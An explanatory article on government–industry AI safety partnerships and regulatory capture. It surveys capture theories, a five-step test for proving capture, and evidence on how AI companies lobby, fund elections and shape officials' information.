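# Regulatory capture and unequal access in government–industry AI safety partnerships

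## What is a government–industry AI safety partnership?

In a government–industry AI safety partnership, public officials and AI companies work together on the dangers of the most capable AI systems. A company may let officials test a model before its public release, sign a list of safety promises, help write a technical standard, or advise a ministry on a draft rule. Most partnerships date from 2023 or later, and in most, no law requires the company to take part. They usually involve a handful of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

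The arrangements are meant to improve safety, but they also raise suspicions about industry influence. A company that regularly briefs officials about its technology gets to know them, hears what they are planning and has a chance to change it. A start-up or a university department may never meet them. Some critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that industry influence has produced a policy that goes against the public interest. Defenders reply that nobody can oversee a technology without talking to the people who make it.

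### Why governments want them

The labs hold most of what a government would need to judge the risks for itself. Until a lab releases a model, only the lab can run it, so officials who want to know before its release whether it could help someone make a chemical weapon have to ask the lab for access. Testing a large model thoroughly also takes a lot of computing power, which the labs own or rent. Few people can design a good test, and a lab can pay them far more than a civil service can. The labs also know which models are in training, what those models can already do and roughly when they will go on sale, while an official who relies on published papers finds out months later.

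Public budgets are small by comparison. The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The countries that moved first mostly chose not to pass laws requiring companies to give the government access to their models. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compared the bodies that Britain, the United States and Japan set up in 2023 and 2024, and found that none had regulatory powers. They saw advantages in this, because the institutes stayed small and expert and avoided some political fights. But an institute without these powers has to negotiate for access. Araujo and colleagues thought that being part of government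 probably helped, since a company that refuses a request may face legislation. They don't test this inference, but it is a reason to doubt that companies' cooperation is entirely voluntary.

Politicians of quite different views have accepted the case for cooperation. In November 2026 a group of governments declared in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government, that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. President Donald Trump, who prefers to let the companies police themselves, told reporters that September that the models are so complex that outsiders find it very hard to get into them. But if officials cannot understand the models without the labs' help, they will also struggle to notice when that help is slanted.

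### Who takes part

Many AI developers are smaller than the frontier labs. Some train their own models with less money, and others build products on top of a lab's model. These developers are sometimes included in partnerships. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Mistral, a French company much smaller than its American rivals, signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

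Academic researchers mostly study models from outside, through the same products that the public uses. CAISI has offered some of them a way in, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest-researcher posts and collaborations with non-profits among the routes. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.)

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside both the lab and the government that test a lab's models or its safety claims. METR and Apollo Research are two early examples. According to Araujo and colleagues, safety testing took off in late 2022 and early 2023, when the companies and a few non-profit evaluators did the work. Commercial firms have since joined them. Scale, a company best known for supplying training data, worked with the American institute to build a test of chemistry risks, according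 to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Civil society groups have no AI models to offer and usually no contracts, so they campaign, submit comments and request documents. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not disclose the text. The following month, a coalition asked for the text in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. The signatories argued that Congress could not sensibly write rules for frontier AI without seeing the administration's framework.

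Three bodies matter most on the government side. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test frontier models and do research, but neither can penalize a lab that refuses to cooperate. UK AISI describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The European Union's AI Office also has a safety unit and an interest in testing, but it is a regulator that enforces the EU's AI Act, so labs have a legal duty in their dealings with it that they don't have with the other two.

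Both institutes changed their name and emphasis in 2025. On 14 February, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work would not change, but ministers also announced a new team on criminal misuse and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, which made the government a business partner of a company whose models its institute tests. In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from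 U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. CAISI was to keep testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and also to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Observers disagreed about how much the change to the US institute mattered. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. ARI, in a statement by MacKenzie titled *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as a continuation of the core mission under a new name. Both views have some support, since the institute kept its testing work but was also given the job of resisting foreign rules. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement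 on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) drew attention to the British institute's new closeness to the defence establishment.

TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The American body, CAISI, is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks in almost the same words as in 2025, and most writing about its agreements uses the name CAISI.

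The centre's place in government is less settled. By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information. Critics told the Associated Press that such closeness could lead to findings being softened to please the industry, ABC News reported. Others thought it might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

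### Five forms of partnership

Voluntary commitments are the loosest form of partnership. Several companies sign a public list of promises, with a government as host and witness. Seven companies made such pledges at the White House in July 2023, and sixteen promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish their plans for handling severe risks. In the latest American list, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls on their models and to outside audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the deal "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it. According to TechSpot, the companies can apparently pick their own auditors and keep the findings to themselves.

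Under a testing agreement, a lab lets a government body examine its models, often before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. These agreements are only worth signing with companies that have an advanced model of their own, and there are very few of those. Officials don't need an agreement to test a model that anyone can download, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026.

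In a consultation, officials publish a draft and invite comments. NIST announced that CAISI is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is roughly how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Sometimes officials also bring in outsiders to help write the text, as they did for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anyone may respond to an open consultation, though a lab with a policy department will find it easier than a researcher with a full teaching load.

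Standards committees and consortia do slower and more technical work, such as agreeing on what a test should measure and how to report the result. NIST founded a consortium for this in 2023 with more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and gave it six task groups. One of them writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that then go to the private bodies where industry settles the final text. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, only organisations can join, and each must sign a research contract that names every person taking part. Members may describe the consortium in public only in wording that NIST supplies, and they must send NIST any opinion article for clearance. These limits on speech matter little to a company but are a real drawback for a campaign group or an academic, whose usefulness depends on speaking freely.

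Advisory bodies are groups of outsiders that a government asks for advice. They do not make the decisions, so their influence depends on who sits on them and whether officials listen. President Trump has asked one, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, for a report on the risks of AI. In September 2026, he also announced a board to oversee the safety of AI tools, without saying who would be on it.

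### Access, influence and capture

Arguments about these partnerships often conflate claims of access, influence and capture, which need different evidence. Access means taking part in discussions or having the model, influence means changing a decision, and capture means changing it against the public interest.

Unequal access can exist without regulatory capture. Suppose a ministry is drafting a rule that AI companies must report serious accidents within three days. A large lab asks for a private meeting and gets one, while two start-ups and a university group ask and hear nothing back. At the meeting the lab argues for thirty days. The officials find the argument weak and publish the rule with three days in it, as they had always intended. Only the lab had access, but there was no capture because the lab had no influence on the rule, which would have been the same without the meeting.

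Suppose the lab had brought records showing that most reports written within three days are wrong about the cause of the accident, and the officials had therefore added a fuller second report after thirty days. The lab would have influenced the officials, probably to the public's benefit. Capture would require the officials to give the lab its thirty days at the public's expense, perhaps by leaving other companies exposed to the same fault for a month.

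Even in the first version, the meeting did some harm, because the lab learned what the rule would say and the start-ups did not. This is bad luck or bad manners if it happens once, but if it happens every time, it is an access asymmetry, a lasting difference in who has access to officials, unreleased models, confidential information or the drafting of rules. One can object to that as unfair or bad for competition without claiming that any rule has changed.

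Access is much easier to document than influence or capture, because meetings, agreements and memberships leave records. Showing influence requires working out what officials would have done without it. Showing capture also requires a defensible view of what was in the public interest, and people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about that.

CAISI's list of tasks is fair evidence of unequal access. It makes the centre the industry's main contact in government and does not mention universities or civil society, although CAISI has signed a research agreement with at least one non-profit, OpenMined. It is less clear whether the instruction to resist burdensome foreign regulation is evidence of regulatory capture. An administration that disliked regulation for its own reasons could have written it without hearing from any company, though American AI companies surely welcome it and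 may have influenced it.

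## What counts as regulatory capture, and how could it be shown?

Whether CAISI's instruction to resist foreign rules is a sign of capture depends partly on which theory of capture is used. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have proposed several since the 1970s. These theories differ on how an industry gets what it wants from government, and on whether it wants more regulation or less.

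### Stigler and the market for regulation

The best-known theory of capture comes from the University of Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry usually gets regulation for itself, and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Many of his colleagues assumed instead that governments regulate an industry to protect the public. Nearly every discussion of capture now cites the article, although Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

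Companies might want regulation because a government can keep competitors out of a market much more easily than they can. A cash subsidy is worth less than it looks because new firms will enter the industry to get a share. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost the country $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. Refiners might have been just as pleased with $2.5 billion in cash, but they would have had to share it with every new refinery. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938.

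It is harder to explain why voters put up with this. Suppose five AI companies want a rule that would bring each of them $60 million in extra profit and cost each of 300 million people $2 in higher prices. The companies would gain $300 million and the public would lose $600 million, leaving the country $300 million worse off. But few people would spend an evening reading a draft rule to save $2, while one company could pay for a $10 million lobbying campaign by itself and still come out $50 million ahead. If one person in a hundred gave $2 to fight the rule, opponents would raise $6 million, before subtracting the cost of finding three million donors.

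Stigler did not expect elections to stop industries from getting the laws they wanted, because people vote rarely and on all issues at once. A politician who turns down ten large industries makes ten well-funded enemies, while the voters who each save a few dollars will probably never know they did. An industry can also help parties get the votes and money they need. Stigler guessed that the more concentrated an industry was, the more it could invest in getting favorable laws.

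Stigler's own data gave the theory only moderate support. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, and Stigler found tighter limits where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed best with trains. But states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, as one would expect if officials cared about damage to the roads. A second study, of when states began to license occupations such as barbers and vets, gave results that Stigler called "not robust". Small firms also sometimes did better than large ones. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms had more political influence than their market share would suggest. So even if Stigler was right about regulation in general, it doesn't follow that the biggest AI companies will get the best terms.

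### Influence through information and outlook

In Stigler's theory, companies get favourable rules in exchange for votes and money. Later writers focused more on what companies know. In 1991 the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published a mathematical model with a legislature, an agency and a regulated firm. The firm knows its costs and the legislature doesn't, but the agency sometimes finds out. If the agency reports that the costs are low, the legislature will pay the firm less, so the firm has a reason to reward the agency for keeping quiet, perhaps by offering an official a good job later. The legislature can respond by paying the agency for honest reports, or by choosing rules that leave the firm less to gain from secrecy. The model could be applied to AI by replacing the firm's costs with the results of a lab's own safety tests.

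Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, place this among the models of implicit bribery and criticize the two economists' later book on regulation for offering no empirical test of the theory. In a 2006 review of the field, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó gave a broad and a narrow definition of capture, both quoted by Dickinson (2026) in *Law Proofing the Future*. Broadly, capture is the process by which special interests affect any kind of state intervention. Narrowly, it is the process by which regulated monopolies end up manipulating the agencies that are supposed to control them. The broad definition can't separate good influence from bad, because it would include a company that talks officials out of a mistake.

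An agency may also favour an industry without being bribed. *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) describes recent work in which a government can get information from companies only by bringing its agency's preferences closer to theirs, which results in partial capture. This fits voluntary AI testing well, since a lab can stop working with a government body that it finds hostile. Whether the public loses depends on what the officials learn and how far they have to move towards the lab's preferences to learn it.

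Companies can also give officials too much information. Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, called this "information capture" in a 2010 article. American agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a draft rule, which have no length limit. A company can submit thousands of pages of technical argument, and officials have to work through them in case a court later asks whether they did. Public-interest groups with small budgets can't keep up and drop out. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, by von Knebel, applies the term to AI regulators and includes the opposite tactic, where a company shares only the evidence that suits it.

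*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) discusses regulators who honestly believe they are serving the public. In passages quoted by the online magazine ProMarket, Kwak argued that before the 2008 crisis the financial industry seemed to have convinced American agencies that deregulation was good for everyone. He said regulators might be easy to convince because they tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. An official who studied machine learning alongside a frontier lab's staff might be influenced in all three ways, but knowing the subject would probably also make the official better at the job.

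Carpenter and Moss accept that cultural capture can happen, but they hold it to the same standard as any other kind of capture. The companies must have set out to shape officials' outlook for their own benefit, and the public must have been harmed. Friendship and shared assumptions are not enough, so this standard may exclude much of what worried Kwak, since people can come to think alike without anyone planning it.

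### Stricter rules or weaker ones

Stigler worried about industries that acquire regulation, but Carpenter and Moss observed that most recent complaints are about industries that escape it. They call this corrosive capture, in which organised companies weaken a rule or its enforcement beyond what the legislature intended or the public interest allows. It usually lowers costs for the whole industry, whereas entry barriers benefit some companies at the expense of others. They thought cultural capture was more likely to help with deregulation, because companies can more easily agree on a message that would save all of them money.

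People who accuse AI companies of capture therefore often have opposite outcomes in mind. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the economists' story of the Baptists and the bootleggers. Baptists campaigned against alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because the bans closed their legal competitors. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, whose sincere worries help established companies get rules that protect them from competition. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, found that most commentators on AI use "capture" to mean this kind of protection, although most of the experts they interviewed worried more about weak rules or none. They also doubted the sincerity of some accusations from companies, which can use the charge against rules they dislike.

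Critics could allege capture whether a legislature passed or rejected a bill to license anyone who trains a very large model. R Street could say that the big labs had shut out their rivals if the bill passed, and campaigners for regulation could say that the labs had escaped oversight if it failed. The allegation therefore tells us little until the critic says which result would have served the public. The remedies also conflict, because R Street would presumably want to repeal the licence and the campaigners would want to strengthen it.

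Some rules are lax for one part of the industry and strict for another. One expert warned Wei and colleagues that lawmakers might remove duties from the developers of general-purpose models and leave them on the companies that deploy those models. Smaller firms that build on the labs' models would then bear the cost of compliance. Such a law might also make AI less safe. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to study a developer of a base model and a firm that adapts it. It finds that badly designed minimum requirements can lower overall safety, because the developer relies on the other firm's legal duties and does less itself.

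Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. In weak capture, industry influence makes a rule less useful, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Strong capture does so much damage that the public would be better off without the rule, or with a new rule and a new agency in its place. If the companies engineered the imaginary $300 million rule described above, that would be strong capture, because people pay $600 million and get nothing for it. If the rule also prevented accidents that would have cost the public $1 billion, the capture would be weak at most. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture affects most, perhaps all, regulatory systems and that strong capture is far less common, so evidence of capture is not automatically a reason to scrap a rule.

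### Why AI may be especially vulnerable

Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture. Dickinson reports the reasons: the technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Older theories help explain why these conditions matter. Five labs can agree on a position more easily than five thousand software firms, so concentration makes the kind of lobbying Stigler described easier. Companies can also hide or trade what they know and officials don't, as in Laffont and Tirole's model. Fast change keeps officials behind because they have to keep learning how new models work.

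Dickinson adds that hiring experts will not solve the problem, because even officials who understand the technology don't know as much as the companies about how people use it, how engineers adjust it after release and what trade-offs managers accept. Officials therefore ask the companies, and the companies may present their own internal practices as "best practice", leaving competitors who work differently to catch up.

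Metcalf makes a good case for caution, but only by showing that capture is a risk. The conditions Metcalf describes exist in every country with a large AI company, whatever the country's rules, so they can't show that any particular rule resulted from capture. Metcalf also defines capture as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly, which fits entry barriers better than missing rules. Dickinson goes further and concludes that governments should mostly avoid special laws for new technology and leave disputes to the courts. Carpenter and Moss had warned against moving so quickly from the danger of capture to deregulation, since an industry may have wanted deregulation in the first place.

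### A five-step test

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. A bad policy that officials came up with on their own is therefore not capture. The outcome can be the text of a rule, a change in how officials enforce a rule, or a change in which institutions do the regulating.

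Researchers who use looser definitions find much more capture. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* describes "corporate capture" as a process by which regulation and public bodies come to serve corporations rather than people. The lab's researchers defined 27 patterns of such behaviour and found 249 cases of them in 100 articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international summits. The patterns are a useful guide to where to look for capture, but a company's behaviour can fit one without changing any policy.

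Carpenter and Moss require proof of capture to include a model of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it, and action by the industry that could plausibly have caused the shift. Together with Wei and colleagues' definition, these requirements give an accuser five things to do.

1. State what the public interest is, clearly enough that someone else could show the account to be wrong.
2. Show that the policy moved away from it, compared with a stated alternative.
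3. Show that the industry wanted this change and worked for it.
4. Identify the channel, such as private meetings, job offers or a flood of comments, through which the industry influenced the people who decided.
5. Rule out other explanations for the change.

Much of the older research would fail to show capture. Stigler thought researchers should infer a policy's real purpose from who gained from it. But as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, nearly every policy makes somebody richer, so a search for winners will almost always find some. Even a good rule may benefit large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that Sam Peltzman, an economist who built on Stigler's work, accepts this. American drug companies, for example, have to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective. Large firms can bear the cost far better than small ones, but patients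 may still be better off on balance.

A motive or a prediction is also weak evidence of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' regulator. Olney wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more it will take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer expected. An email in which an AI executive predicted that CAISI would adopt the company's views would be equally weak evidence.

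The last step is usually the hardest. Carpenter's *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), a chapter of the same book, lists other reasons why an agency's decisions might match an industry's wishes. Officials may be representing the public, which includes people who work in the industry. They may have sound reasons to treat some firms differently from others. Or the industry and the public may want the same thing. An argument that cited CAISI's instruction to resist foreign rules as proof of capture would fail at this step, because the instruction alone doesn't rule out these other reasons.

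Even Stigler's airline example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, is not fully proven, though Carpenter and Moss think it is probably the closest to a fully proven American case. At Senate hearings in 1975, a Justice Department official argued that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of those they were supposed to regulate. But Carpenter and Moss write that the evidence that the airlines themselves caused the shift in policy "remains elusive".

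A test this strict will miss some real capture, as Carpenter and Moss admit, and it will miss more where governments keep their records secret. For example, the White House hasn't published its testing framework, so outsiders can't compare the final text with earlier drafts to look for changes that companies had asked for. The sensible conclusion in such a case is that nobody has shown capture, though it may have happened.

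### A law that the labs wanted

The test is most useful when an industry gets what it wants and the public also benefits. Suppose three large labs lobby hard for a law requiring every company to have powerful new models tested, before release, for their usefulness in making biological weapons. The labs already run such tests. The law passes, and two start-ups that can't afford the tests give up their own models. Suppose also that the tests prevent $900 million a year in harm to the public, and that customers pay $200 million a year more because there is less competition.

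The labs wanted the law and got it through lobbying that can be traced. They may have wanted it mainly to get rid of the start-ups. But the public is $700 million a year better off than it would be with no law, so policy has moved towards the public interest and this is not capture, even if the labs' motives were selfish. Similarly, in Laufer and colleagues' theoretical model, better-designed rules could improve safety and leave both the developer and the firm that adapts its AI model better off.

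Now suppose that the officials' first draft had included a public fund to pay for the start-ups' tests. The fund would have cost taxpayers $20 million a year, kept the start-ups in business and prevented the rise in prices, leaving the public $880 million a year better off than with no law. The labs persuaded the officials to cut it. The final law is still far better than no law, but this is weak capture because the labs' influence has cost the public $180 million a year. If the finance ministry had already refused to pay for the fund, its loss would not be capture, even if the labs welcomed it.

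So whether a law shows capture depends on what one compares it with. Carpenter and Moss use the absence of regulation to separate strong capture from weak, but that comparison alone would not reveal the missing fund. Comparing the law with an ideal one that no legislature would have passed would be equally unfair, because every law would then look like the work of lobbyists. An earlier draft, a rival bill or the officials' written advice makes a better comparison, if available.

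### Disagreement about the public interest

The $900 million is the hardest figure in the example to agree on, because people disagree greatly about how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks the models add little to what a would-be terrorist can find in a library might put the benefit of testing at $100 million a year. The law would then cost the public $100 million more than it was worth, and it would count as strong capture even though the companies, the meetings and the text were the same. Someone who thinks the tests might prevent a pandemic would consider the loss of two start-ups trivial.

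Experts disagree about the goals of AI regulation as well as the size of the danger. In 17 interviews conducted by Wei and colleagues, experts named 14 goals. Nearly all of them wanted to prevent harm, but they differed on aims such as innovation, competitiveness and empowering communities. These aims can conflict. For example, a lab that publishes its model for anyone to download helps researchers and start-ups but may also help criminals.

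Carpenter and Moss call measuring the public interest a problem "as old as democracy itself" and don't claim to have solved it. Some people would go by what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, and others by the costs and benefits that economists calculate. Carpenter and Moss leave the choice to whoever alleges capture, who must then defend it. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using the laws a legislature has passed as a practical measure. By that measure, capture means that special interests have steered policy away from what those laws were meant to do.

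Comparing officials' conduct with what the legislature intended is a better test of capture in the EU than in the US or UK. The AI Act gives the EU's AI Office duties that its conduct can be compared with. A voluntary testing agreement usually has no such law behind it, so there is no legislative intent for officials to depart from. The test is also of little use when the industry shaped the law itself, as it did in many of Stigler's examples.

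Some accusations of capture can be judged without settling the dispute. If a company hid a serious danger from officials to avoid a delay, and the officials approved the model as a result, people with very different views of AI would agree that the public had lost. Most would say the same if officials wrote an exemption for one company without a safety reason. A long mandatory wait before releasing a powerful model is much harder to judge. People who fear the technology will think the wait protects them, while others will resent the lost time. Even a complete record of the lobbying would not show who was right.

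## Through which channels do AI companies influence safety policy?

Anyone who alleges capture has to say how the companies influenced officials. Donations and written comments on draft laws leave a public record, but dinner conversations and an official's hope of a job at one of the companies usually don't. Researchers have therefore asked people who work on AI policy what they see, or searched the news for examples.

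### What experts reported in early 2024

Wei and colleagues took the first approach. In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei held 17 semi-structured online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. Wei prepared questions in advance but could follow up on the answers. One was a group interview, so more than 17 people took part.

The researchers found people with academic or professional expertise in AI policy through published lists of experts, the staff of relevant institutions, Google searches and referrals from people they knew. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, and four with people at European and British think tanks. The team did not contact anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI models. This excluded company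 spokespeople, but also the people who knew best what the companies were trying to do.

Wei showed the interviewees a list of possible channels and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy and whether any were missing.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and other direct contact | 13 |
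| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, jobs or computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting information about AI | 9 |
| Status | Gaining influence through expertise or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping news coverage through sponsorship or personal ties | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving officials or candidates money or other benefits | 4 |

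Only one expert mentioned companies flooding officials with information, the tactic that Wendy Wagner had described in American rulemaking.

Most interviewees feared industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, and two of those were doubtful. One said AI developers had not yet made their products commercially successful, so they weren't trying to shut out rivals through regulation. Another thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had.

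The counts measure how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The sample wasn't random, and Wei's list may have reminded people of channels they would not otherwise have mentioned. The interviews took place before the United States, Britain or the EU had begun enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, so they are best read as a record of informed opinion at that time. The low count for donations in particular looks dated after the 2026 American elections.

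### Looking for capture in the news

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, published its study of news reports in May 2026. Abeba Birhane and the other researchers sorted their 27 mechanisms into five categories. Direct influence on policy includes lobbying and political contributions, and conflicting involvement includes officials moving to industry. Market influence covers companies setting standards among themselves. "Elusion of law" covers breaking existing laws or stretching their meaning. The fifth category is influence over research and public debate.

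Two researchers read each of the 100 articles. Seventy-five were Reuters articles published around the British AI summit and the final AI Act negotiations in late 2023 and early 2024, the Seoul summit in 2024 and the Paris summit in 2025. The researchers drew the other 25 at random from articles they had shared in a private forum, and used them to test the categories. They found 249 instances of the categories, 170 in the Reuters articles and 79 in the other 25. The two most common categories were influence over research and debate, and elusion of law. Forty-nine articles also contained an argument that served to justify the companies' behaviour, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

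The results depended heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones. Movement of staff between government and industry appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively. The higher forum figures are to be expected, because the researchers collected those articles for their coverage of capture. The Reuters figures don't measure how common lobbying is either, because news outlets can report a privacy lawsuit as soon as it is filed, while private meetings usually aren't announced.

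The coding also required a lot of judgement. Before discussing their answers, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. Another team using the same list might get quite different totals.

Some of the behaviour, such as ignoring copyright law while training a model, changes no policy. The researchers write that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, but they conclude that policymakers should treat it as an emergency, which is more than the count can support. Coding news reports can show which tactics journalists reported and which arguments went with them, but finding out whether a tactic changed a rule requires looking at individual cases.

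### Lobbying, agendas and information

The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of those working in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In Brussels, 77 percent of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. It is hard to tell how much large technology companies have spent on AI lobbying more recently, because American lobbying reports give a total for each client rather than for each issue.

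All this shows that companies have access. One can look for influence by comparing what a company asked for with what it got. In 2021 Google told the Commission that the AI Act should not cover open-source software because such software was critical to innovation. The final law exempts free and open-source AI systems, except for uses that it bans, treats as high-risk or subjects to transparency duties. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) presents this as a case of industry getting the exemption it wanted. It may be, but university researchers and volunteer programmers also had reasons to want an exemption, so the match between Google's request and the law does not show whose argument persuaded the legislators.

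Agenda-setting happens earlier, often before there is a draft. In one of Wei's interviews, grantmakers at a technology foundation described companies telling officials that the United States must not regulate general-purpose AI if it wants to beat China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the underlying belief the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that governments can become more secure by giving up safety oversight to achieve dominance in AI. Abiri writes that many policymakers have held this belief since 2022, and argues that a race without safeguards endangers everyone in it. Companies clearly benefit from the belief, but it is harder to show that they caused it, because governments have had their own reasons to worry about Chinese technology and lobbyists may just be telling them what they already think.

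Companies can also steer a discussion towards technical detail. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the military knows the numbers far better and can always produce more. A British expert worried that civil society groups lose their place in the debate when officials treat a political question as a technical one. But officials need to get the details right, so some of these discussions would happen even if no company wanted them.

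One European interviewee cited GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as an example of a company controlling information. OpenAI disclosed less about it than about its earlier models, while other developers were still publishing some of the same kinds of data. This left officials with less information about how the model was built, whether or not OpenAI had good commercial or security reasons for withholding it. Another interviewee, a leader at an American think tank, said that companies choose favourable examples of responsible use to make regulation seem less necessary.

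### Election money on both sides

In August 2025 a network called Leading the Future began raising money for the 2026 congressional elections. It consists mainly of super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network favours rapid AI development and lighter regulation. It and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traces the network's tactics and some of its consultants to the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 campaign, which used the same approach.

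A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later and says it supports tighter regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to its side (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the non-profit did not spend the money on elections.

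AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to super PACs and similar groups before the elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Corporations in all industries had spent $517 million on federal elections months before polling day, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*. The two sums give a sense of scale, but the first isn't a share of the second, because only the first includes gifts from individuals.

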